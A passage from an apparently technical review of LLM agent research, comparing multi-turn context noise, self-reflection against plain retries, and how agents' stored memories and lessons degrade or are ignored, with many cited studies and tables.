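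Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the decline to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. This explanation fits the models' early guesses, since a model that waited or asked a question would have less to correct. It also limits how far the result applies to agents, because a coding agent usually receives its full task at the start, although it discovers new requirements as it works.

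A follow-up with newer models found a smaller effect. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of conversation. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations.

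Replacing the model's replies with a single word also shortened the context. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and tested this on 264 conversations. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single word. The benefit therefore came from removing what the model had written, not from shortening the context.

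Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-turn version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most individual replacements changed nothing. Because they chose conversations with poor results and tried about six replacements in each, some of the improvements may be due to chance. Still, the pattern is a reason not to delete all of an agent's past output. A few replies cause the harm, and nobody has shown how to identify them before the task ends.

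### Do stronger models resist noise?

Supporters of full replay counter that noise is a temporary problem because each generation of models handles it better. They have good evidence for this when it comes to length. The steep losses in masked text came from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest models in the running-total experiment no longer declined over 100 turns of clean history. Thinking also lets models work much longer without losing track. When Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could add no more than six.

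Stronger recent models have shown small or inconsistent losses from reading a whole conversation history. Gemini 3 Flash did 4.5 points worse with the full history than with only the relevant part. GPT-5.6 Luna did somewhat worse with the full history than with the best search on LongMemEval-S, but better on the harder MINT-Eval. Those histories fill only part of a modern context window, so these results are weak evidence of how a model performs close to its limit.

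Qwen3-14B made nine errors involving outdated facts, while Qwen2.5-7B made 41. Qwen3-14B is both newer and twice as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of size. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models that did best when given the whole instruction at once did not reliably lose the least performance over several turns.

Upgrading the model won't fix all of the harm. No model can tell which of two undated addresses is current, or read evidence that irrelevant memories have pushed out of the search results, which is why Qwen3-235B still lost 16 points with HippoRAG. Developers therefore still have to record dates, mark replaced facts and test the search on a memory store as large as the one the agent will eventually have.

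## Does reflection help more than another attempt?

Besides a critique, a reflecting agent usually gets another attempt and more tokens, and sometimes extra tools or feedback that its first answer was wrong. Any of these can raise its score, so a fair test compares it with the same agent given the same tools and feedback and a similar budget of attempts and tokens, but no critique. Reflection can also do harm, because a critique adds more of the model's own writing to the context, which may carry an early mistake into the next attempt.

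### Matching the budget

A single chain of reasoning might take 300 tokens, and three rounds of self-criticism 1,600. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested what a model achieves if it spends the extra tokens on independent attempts instead:

1. The model answered each question 16 times.
2. Mirzaei drew samples of these answers, from one to all 16, and took the most common answer in each sample. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens generated.
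3. He compared each method with the point on that curve at the method's own cost, counting every critique and check.

In a study of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 math problems, no method reliably beat repeated sampling. Methods in which the model inspected its own output did worse in all 18 comparisons. With the 7B model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling. The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern, because ten of the study's 36 comparisons were significantly negative but only two remained so after a correction for the number of tests.

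Without an outside check, the standard procedure retries a question only if the model rates its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model rated all its answers correct, so it never retried, and Mirzaei had to force the retries.

The models were small and had no tools, and voting only works if correct answers match exactly, which two good patches for the same bug rarely do. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to coding agents, but it shows how much of an apparent gain from reflection can come from extra tokens.

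### Right answers turned wrong

A model that reconsiders its answers can also spoil good ones. Suppose a share a of its first answers is right, and reflection fixes a share r of the wrong answers but spoils a share h of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

If 80% of a model's first answers are right, reflection that corrects a fifth of the wrong ones adds four percentage points to accuracy, but making 5% of the right ones wrong cancels that gain. At 90% initial accuracy, making about 2.2% of the right answers wrong is enough to cancel the gain from the same correction rate. Reflection is therefore less able to help a more accurate model and more able to harm it. This fits the summary of earlier research in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), which says reflection works best when questions are hard, initial accuracy is low and an outside check is available.

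In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Earlier studies often missed this harm because many of the gains they reported depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the models never revised a right answer.

In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 revise its answers to school math problems over several rounds. Accuracy rose steadily when they counted only wrong answers that became right, but it was unstable and fell by as much as 3.0% when they also counted right answers that became wrong. This happened even when the model could check its work with tools such as a code executor, although with tools it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

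In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times in two ways, asking it to revise its first answer or, as a control, to answer again from scratch. The main task was to pick, from four choices, the reasoning behind an answer to a math problem. Reflection made no measurable difference for four of the five models and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 2.0 points. On questions about the order of events, Claude gained 1.8 points, a significant improvement that Tao and colleagues overlook in their text. When the models had to guess a film reviewer's rating from the review, all five did significantly worse after reflecting.

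People who followed the same procedure improved. Their average accuracy on the math task rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and they changed fewer answers than the models did. The prompt may have put the models at a disadvantage, because it required them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. With a more neutral prompt, performance on film ratings still got worse, but by less. Newer models didn't improve either. On the math task, GPT-5-mini lost 0.4 points on its second pass and GPT-5.2 lost 1.1.

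### Giving both agents the same tools

In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of using the same model, in about 18,000 runs across four models and ten benchmarks. In the direct condition, the model answered without tools. In the ReAct condition, it used tools in an ordinary agent loop, without a critique. In the reflection condition, it produced an answer with the same tools, then criticized and revised it up to three times.

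| Model | Direct answer (%) | Tool loop (%) | Reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.0 | 44.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 41.3 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.9 | 26.9 | 26.3 |

Reflection scored lower than the tool loop with all four models while using more than twice as many tokens. Reflection used 9.4 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and the tool loop used 4.0 times as many.

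Whether reflection appears to help GPT-5 on GAIA depends on the comparison. The model scored 28% with direct answers, 72% with a plain tool loop, and 58% with tools and reflection. The tools therefore explain the 30-point gain over direct answers, and adding reflection to them lowered the score by 14 points. On SEAL, another test that rewards searching, GPT-5 scored 46% with reflection and 28% with the plain loop.

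Some of the scores look more like faults in the harness than failures of reasoning. For example, Qwen3-Max got 83% on MMLU with direct answers and 10% with reflection. Without MMLU, the tool loop's lead with Qwen3-Max shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.7. The study is therefore better evidence that reflection wasted tokens than that it made the models worse.

Reflections may add little because many are empty. In a pilot study in *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B stopped every three steps to go through a checklist of their assumptions, consistency and direction. Huang audited 100 of the reflections and found that 90 were boilerplate that reported no problems. The reflections changed the answer in one of 60 Qwen runs and none of the 60 Llama runs. They also used up so much of the output limit that a quarter of the Llama runs ended early. In the paper's broader tests, models that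 checked answers accepted at least 76% of the wrong ones.

### Finding the cause of a failure

To write a useful critique, an agent has to recognize that something went wrong, find where it happened and explain why. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately on 1,821 annotated trajectories from six tasks, including text adventures, household chores and shopping.

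GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were about 94% accurate at detecting whether a trajectory contained a failure, but the researchers had selected trajectories that showed failures, so a model that always answered yes would also have scored well. Both models did much worse on the other questions. Even when the researchers pointed out the steps where the failure occurred, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of failure only 56% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 45%. Fewer than 30% of trajectories passed all three tests.

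The researchers then let agents learn from a trajectory that contained a particular kind of failure, and placed them in a situation where the same kind of failure could happen again. For mistakes confined to a single step, the results were:

| What the model got right about the first failure | Avoided it later, if right (%) | Avoided it later, otherwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| That it happened | 38.5 | 25.0 |
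| That it happened, and where | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| That it happened, where and why | 48.5 | 37.3 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant. Agents avoided the failure only about 21% of the time when the model had located it correctly but misidentified its cause, a figure calculated from the group sizes. A confident wrong diagnosis may therefore be worse than a vague one. These are correlations, though, and some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid.

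*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced Reflexion's original gains. Scores rose from 32% to 44% on HotpotQA and from 81.7% to 89.4% on HumanEval. But in the logs, many reflections restated or defended the original mistake, and revised programs often contained the same indexing error. The replication had no agent that retried without reflecting, so it doesn't show how much the reflections contributed.

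*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) compared retries that used written advice with plain retries, which simply asked the model to replace the failed items. Eight models had to produce trick questions that were not copies of items in published psychological tests. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after another attempt, averaged over plain retries and three kinds of written advice. Failed retries usually broke the same rule as before, in 89% of cases without advice and 84% to 85% with it, so the advice hardly helped the models avoid the fault they had just explained.

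### When feedback comes from outside

The case for reflection is stronger when the agent learns something it could not have worked out alone, such as the result of a test. Tao and colleagues told five models only whether their first answer was right, and all five were 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate than with unaided reflection.

However, a model can't always fix an answer that feedback has marked as wrong. The models corrected between 17% and 41% of these answers. Picking at random from the three remaining choices would have corrected 33%, and two of the models did much worse. Weaker models benefited mainly because the feedback identified which answers to leave alone.

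Outside feedback also helps an agent that writes no critique, because it can keep trying until an answer passes. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on planning, graph coloring and a number puzzle, using a program that reliably checked each solution. Repeating the original prompt until an answer passed worked about as well as telling the model what was wrong. In two of the three areas, more detailed feedback lowered performance. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis, 2025) also found that simple retries after wrong answers often outperformed more elaborate reasoning methods.

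In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran one of the fairest tests of whether reflection helps agents more than another attempt. Every method started each task from the same first attempt. If that failed, the method had up to five more attempts and stopped at the first success. The plain retry agent kept nothing from its earlier attempts, and the researchers adapted ACE to learn only from failures on the current task. They tested the methods on MiniWoB, a set of small computer tasks, and the WebShop store.

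| Test and model | Plain retry (%) | Reflexion (%) | ACE (%) | VEX² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 58.0 |

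Reflexion beat plain retry in four of the six settings and lost in the two that used GLM-4.7-FlashX. Its largest gain, 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, is well outside sampling noise (interval 8 to 25). Reflection can therefore help more than another attempt, but this depends on the model. The comparison slightly favors Reflexion because the budget limits the number of attempts but not the extra calls that write the reflections.

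The last column shows VEX², the researchers' own method. After each failure, the model lists several possible approaches, divides the remaining attempts among them and picks one to try next. In one case, the agent had selected the requested color of makeup foundation but still bought the wrong one. The model assigned three of its five remaining attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the options on the first one and none to repeating the same purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² was the only method that beat plain retry in all six settings, although its gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

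Feedback helps most when it identifies a specific fault. *DecompGym* (2026) has agents write programs that solve optimization problems by breaking them into smaller ones, and a judge explains any rejection. With up to three attempts, agents that reflected on the explanation solved 963 combinations of model and problem, 27 more than agents that started afresh. Agents that started afresh needed up to ten attempts to solve 963, by which point those that reflected had solved 970, so the main benefit of reflection was that it took fewer attempts.

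After the judge rejected a program's method, 42 of the 44 next attempts with reflection passed that check, compared with 40 of 101 without it. Reflection was much less useful when the method was valid but the solution wasn't good enough. That problem accounted for 43 of the 59 failed reflection retries. Reflecting agents also received their previous program, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of having a program to edit.

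### What five attempts cost

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) measured the inference cost of Reflexion with perfect feedback. Diehl and Lim tested GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. A controller compared each answer with the correct one, which the model never saw, and allowed up to five attempts. Scores are average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

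| Method | F1 | Model calls per question | Cost per question ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9 | 3.24 | 0.0031 |
| Reflexion, up to five attempts | 58.6 | 12.41 | 0.0115–0.0127 |
| Evidence-Inference Reconstruction | 66.9 | 4.85 | 0.0074 |

Reflexion scored 10.6 points above a single attempt, at about four times the cost. Only 6.6 of those points came from the retries. The Reflexion agent's first attempts, before any reflection, already averaged 51.9, about 4 points above the single-attempt baseline, probably because Reflexion used a different prompt.

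Even those points may not come from reflection, because the study did not test an agent that retried under the same stopping rule without a critique. Bai and colleagues made that comparison on 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-4o-mini. Plain retries raised the score from 36% to 50% in five attempts, and retries with reflection reached 49%.

Diehl and Lim's own method avoids retries. The agent collects source passages in one run, then a fresh call answers the question from those passages alone, without seeing the agent's earlier reasoning. In one example, which asked for the aunt of a medieval earl, the Reflexion agent found passages that identified his mother and her sister, yet gave the mother's name in all five attempts and used 22 calls. A fresh reading of the same kind of evidence gave the right answer. This agrees with the finding in split conversations that removing a model's earlier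 replies can improve its final answer. Reflexion did slightly better in one setting, when Haiku 4.5 had to search millions of Wikipedia passages, but it used 32.6 calls per question, compared with 12.0 for Diehl and Lim's method.

### How often to reflect

Reflecting at every step interrupts an agent that may be doing well. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, OPPO's AI agent team (2025) tested different reflection schedules on GAIA with GPT-4.1. A judge model scored each step, and the agent received a reflection only when the score was below a threshold.

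| When the agent received a reflection | Score (%) | Correct answers out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.76 | 92 |
| At every step | 55.15 | 91 |
| After steps scored below 8 | 53.33 | 88 |
| After steps scored below 5 | 52.12 | 86 |
| After steps scored below 2 | 56.36 | 93 |

Reflecting only on the worst steps scored highest, but it got just one more question right than not reflecting at all. Scores didn't rise steadily as reflection became rarer. The experiment gives little reason to reflect often, and only weak evidence that choosing when to reflect helps.

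Making more attempts helped much more than reflection. When the agent made four complete attempts and a model compared the results side by side, the score rose to 63.03%, or 104 correct answers. This takes roughly four times the work of one attempt. The comparison mattered, because a majority vote among the attempts reached only 56.8%. In Mirzaei's tests, by contrast, models with 1.5 billion parameters were much worse than a vote at choosing among their own answers. The difference may arise because GPT-4.1 is a far more capable judge and because answers to research questions vary more in wording than answers to math problems.

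To study timing across attempts, Bai and colleagues had the agent write a reflection after every failure but hid the reflections during some of the following attempts. On 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini, agents that always saw their reflections solved 76.1% by the third attempt and then stopped improving. Agents that never saw them reached 74.6% after six attempts, and agents that saw them three-quarters of the time reached 81.3%.

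Agents that always reflected solved only two more tasks than agents that never did, whereas reflection beat plain retry by 22 points in the original Reflexion experiments with GPT-3. The reflecting agents solved 15 tasks that the others missed, but missed 13 that the others solved. A reflection can lead the agent to the right correction or tie it to a mistaken explanation, so an occasional attempt without the reflection gives the agent a chance to avoid repeating the mistake.

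### Reflection and models that reason before answering

Current models often reconsider and check their work while reasoning, before they answer, so a prompt to check the answer again may repeat that work. GPT-5 answered 90% of the AIME competition problems correctly without tools, 86.7% in the tool loop and 75% with reflection. Weatherhead and colleagues also found that models marketed for their reasoning gained no more from reflection than other models.

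A prompt can still supply facts or criteria that the model would not otherwise consider. The PreFlect agent, for instance, gained mainly when it had a specific list of planning errors to look for. Written reflections are also useful when the harness resets the context between attempts, since the model would otherwise lose its reasoning about the first failure. The results from newer models depend on the kind of failure. In *DecompGym*, reflection raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 5 solved within three attempts from 61 to 78 out of 81. GPT-6 Luna, which mostly failed because its solutions weren't good enough, solved 75 with reflection and 76 without.

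Developers can also train models to reflect better. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* rewards a model for its reflection when the next attempt succeeds. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) argues that prompts can only bring out abilities a model already has. Its method has the agent review finished trajectories and judge how far each step had brought it toward the goal, then trains the agent on those judgments.

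### When reflection is worth triggering

If an outside check can recognize success, the decision depends on the cost of a retry. Suppose a plain retry costs c and succeeds with probability p. An agent that keeps retrying then spends c/p per success on average. If a reflection adds a cost of k and raises the probability to q, the average becomes (c + k)/q. Reflection is worthwhile when

$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 + \frac{k}{c}$$

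The coding agent in the earlier example reads 2.7 million tokens in a run, and its last context holds 103,000. One reflection on the whole run adds about 4% to the reading, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from, say, 25% to just over 26%. Reflecting after every turn would roughly double the reading, so the chance of success would also have to double. In *DecompGym*, 66% of retries with reflection succeeded, compared with 39% without, so reflection would have been worthwhile there even if it had made each retry use nearly 70% more compute. The formula assumes that the probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, but in practice they fall as the easier tasks drop out.

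Reflection is therefore most useful after a failed test, an error message or a rejected result, especially if the feedback identifies the fault and each attempt is expensive. If the next attempt fails in the same way, the agent should try a different approach or start again without the critique. Without an outside check, an agent is usually better off making several independent attempts and comparing them, provided its mistakes can be undone.

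## Do stored lessons stay accurate, and do agents use them well?

A bad reflection in a retry loop affects only one task, but a bad entry in a lasting store can mislead the agent on every similar task that follows. If the agent also stores its work on those tasks, the error can spread to new entries.

### Agents copy similar past cases

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

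- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It retrieved four past cases for each of 2,392 questions.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It retrieved one past case for each of 2,000 traffic situations.
- The CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks in network traffic. It retrieved three past cases for each of 1,200 samples.

Xiong and colleagues studied agents whose memories each held a past task and what the agent did, with no lesson drawn from it. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following, and it helps when the stored output is correct but makes the agent repeat old mistakes when it is not.

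They then compared four rules for adding memories. The first kept a fixed memory of 100 to 180 good starting examples. The second added every finished task. The third, coarse selection, used a language model to judge which results to add, and for EHRAgent this judgment was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The fourth, strict selection, added only results that matched the correct answer closely enough. This check stood in for a human reviewer.

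| Rule for adding memories | EHRAgent (%) | AgentDriver (%) | CIC-IoT agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Coarse selection | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict selection | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding every output to memory gave the lowest score for all three agents. EHRAgent answered fewer than one question in five correctly with its fixed memory, so most of what it added was wrong. The CIC-IoT agent was correct about 60% of the time, and adding everything hardly changed its score. Letting the model judge what to add helped EHRAgent a great deal but left AgentDriver with a lower score than it had with its fixed memory. An unreliable judge did less harm in ReasoningBank, possibly because an agent can't copy a general strategy as directly as it can copy a past output.

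To measure how errors spread, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better with the correct paths. This advantage grew over time under coarse selection and under the rule that added everything, as one would expect if the agent copies errors, stores the results and copies them again. Under strict selection the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

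### Deleting cases that lead to failures

Checking results before storing them doesn't catch every bad memory. Some stored cases were correct but made poor examples, because new tasks that looked similar needed a different output. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested two rules for deleting memories, separately and together. One removes cases that the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The other waits until the agent has retrieved a case about five times, then deletes it if

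$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \Phi_m \le \beta$$

where n is the number of times the agent has retrieved the case, Φ is the evaluator's score for each of those tasks, and β is a threshold. With strict selection and a strict evaluator, the results were:

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent (%) | Cases left | AgentDriver (%) | Cases left | CIC-IoT agent (%) | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 1,012 | 50.9 | 1,178 | 63.3 | 860 |
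| Rarely used | 39.0 | 302 | 50.9 | 467 | 61.8 | 148 |
| Poor results | 42.7 | 784 | 51.8 | 846 | 67.7 | 755 |
| Both | 42.9 | 248 | 49.8 | 323 | 63.5 | 82 |

EHRAgent did best when it kept about a quarter of its cases. But deleting cases based on their results requires a reliable evaluator. When a language model judged the results, this rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge's mistakes also led the harness to delete good cases.

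In the version of the paper published a year later, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored memories. Like Simsek's Memory Worth score, these labels can undervalue memories that the agent needs mainly for hard tasks. They are also free only when the agent finds out whether it succeeded.

### What repeated consolidation does to lessons

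These three agents stored past cases unchanged. ExpeL, ACE and similar systems turn experience into general lessons and keep editing them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens to lessons over many such edits. They often gave the model correct solutions to learn from, so that bad experience could not explain a failure.

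Their main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles in which the model sees colored grids before and after a change and writes a program that reproduces the change. There are six types of puzzle, including one in which the change affects only the largest objects and one in which it affects only the objects inside a frame. The researchers compared one-pass consolidation, in which the model reads all the solutions together and writes its lessons once, with streamed consolidation, in which it updates its lessons after each problem or small batch.

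GPT-5.4 first solved 19 problems without memory. It then drew lessons from the correct solutions to those same problems and tried them again. With one-pass lessons it still solved nearly all of them. With streamed lessons its accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%, and in the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the experiments in the body show that it is roughly the success rate.)

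Measuring the loss from the starting score of 100% overstates it, because the researchers picked problems that the model had just solved, and it doesn't solve such problems every time. When they repeated the test ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons. That 14-point gap is a better estimate of the harm from streaming.

The researchers also tested 33 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory:

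| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1 | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 |

After one round, the average success rate had hardly changed, but the model failed all ten attempts on 11 of the problems. If it still had a 50% chance on each attempt, it would fail all ten on only about one problem in a thousand. The lessons had therefore made some problems much harder for the model, and others must have become easier, because the average barely changed.

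### Newer models and other memory systems

Stronger models had the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues let four of them run a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memory however it liked. They tested each on 50 puzzles as the memory developed:

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
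| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined. Some of the decline is probably chance, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. GPT-5.5's initial gain was only one puzzle, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory. The table is good evidence that more updates don't keep improving a memory, but weaker evidence that they eventually make it worse than having no memory.

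The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, and each one fell from its best score in at least one setting. Even ACE, which avoids full rewrites, ended 50 points below its peak on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5.

### How good experience becomes a bad lesson

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes:

- The model groups cases that don't belong together. When it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often combined different types into one lesson.
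- It leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it first had to clean the object.
- It fits the lesson too closely to a narrow set of examples. After repeated updates on one type of puzzle, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single stored lesson can cause failures. In the WebShop store, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

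To find which part of the update did the damage, the researchers limited what the model could see or change. These are GPT-5.4's scores after 400 puzzles, with an update after each one:

| What the memory contains | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Lessons that the model can rewrite | 43.2 |
| Lessons that the model can only add to | 50.0 |
| Lessons that the model can add or delete, but not rewrite | 64.0 |
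| Lessons that the model adds without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| The original solutions | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Preventing rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs with rewriting. Hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy by another 20 points, which suggests that a flawed lesson does much of its harm by influencing the lessons the model writes next.

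Updating less often is more practical than hiding earlier lessons. When earlier lessons were hidden, the model couldn't avoid duplicating them, and with eight puzzles per update the store grew until it no longer fit in the context. Accuracy at that batch size was also slightly lower than when the lessons were visible. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time and could rewrite its lessons, accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% for one at a time. With more examples in view, it could better tell which ones belonged together.

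### Raw episodes are hard to beat

The original solutions scored higher than any set of lessons drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result on ALFWorld, where they put a log of past episodes into the context. With GPT-5.4-mini, success over four runs averaged 51.6% without memory and 91.1% with the log. Success was 75.3% with lessons written by ACE, 69.1% with those from Agent Workflow Memory, and 57.1% with those from Dynamic Cheatsheet.

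Calling the log "raw" is slightly misleading, because its entries were summaries, but each summary covered a single episode and the model never merged them. The log also wasn't always better. On AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored 74%, and no version of the log scored above 70%.

In the ReasoningBank experiments, by contrast, short strategies helped more than raw trajectories. The two results are compatible because ReasoningBank never rewrites its strategies and shows the agent only a few at a time. A general lesson can be more useful than the episode it came from, as long as later updates don't distort it.

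Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the agent decide whether to keep an episode or consolidate it into a lesson. Agents with that choice kept mostly raw episodes and, according to the abstract, were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. The benefit was not consistent in the ten-run repeats with GPT-5.4, where agents that could choose did better with one puzzle per update (49.0% versus 43.2%) but worse with eight (39.8% versus 47.8%).

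### Agents often ignore the lessons they are given

An accurate lesson does not help if the agent ignores it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use their memories by damaging those memories and measuring whether the agents' success rates changed. They emptied past trajectories, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with trajectories from other tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, or replaced them with meaningless symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

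They applied these changes to ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory (a memory shared by several agents), using 13 models. On most tasks, removing or replacing the raw trajectories sharply lowered success, while damaging the lessons made little difference. The pattern was the same in small and large versions of Qwen3.

ReasoningBank gives the agent only lessons, so the agent could not have neglected them in favor of raw trajectories. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols left success almost unchanged. Some of ReasoningBank's benefit in these tests must therefore have come from something other than the advice, perhaps just from the extra text in the prompt.

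The "corrupted" lessons are weaker evidence, because most of their wording remained readable. An average can also stay unchanged when lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that the agent solved without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, most of these failures happened because a lesson distracted the agent from the user's goal. In other cases, the agent assumed that a page had the layout a lesson described, or stopped before checking its result.

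Zhao and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to vague lessons. They estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output, and found that the lessons consistently had little effect and the current trajectory had the most. Neither kind of memory mattered much on questions that the model could largely answer from general knowledge. For example, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62% of one set of multi-step questions correctly with its memory intact, and 63% to 65% when the researchers damaged any part of it.

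Vague lessons can also do more harm when the agent does follow them. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that broad lessons hurt performance more than specific ones did, both on superficially similar tasks and on tasks the agent already solved. Before storing a new lesson, their system tests it on 40 tasks by default, including counterexamples and tasks the agent can already solve.

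### WikiTrace: linking each lesson to its source

An agent that can't test a lesson in advance might still check where it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistake this could catch. When an ALFWorld task requires examining an object under a lamp, the agent has to be holding the object, but ExpeL had learned that the task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. In one of the trajectories behind this rule, the task continued while a pencil lay beside the lit lamp and ended only when the agent picked it up. But the agent saw only the rule, so it failed a task that it had solved without memory.

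Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, keeps that evidence available:

1. After each practice task, a model writes up to three lessons, each stating what to do and when it applies. It also writes a short account of why the attempt succeeded or failed.
2. The harness links each lesson to that account and to the full trajectory. It never merges, edits or deletes lessons.
3. For a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past tasks.
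4. The prompt tells the agent to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed attempt, and when an action fails.

The researchers measured benefit and harm separately. They first ran the agent three times on each task without memory and took the majority result, B, as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If M is the result with memory, then

$$\text{Gain} = P(M = 1 \mid B = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

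Gain is the share of usually failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and Regression is the share of usually solved tasks that it fails with memory. The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and covered household tasks, simulated science experiments, Minecraft crafting, everyday apps and customer service. The task counts below are averages per trial, summed across all the tests.

| Memory | Average score (%) | Solved, out of 172 usually failed tasks | Failed, out of 649 usually solved tasks |
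|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without their sources | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

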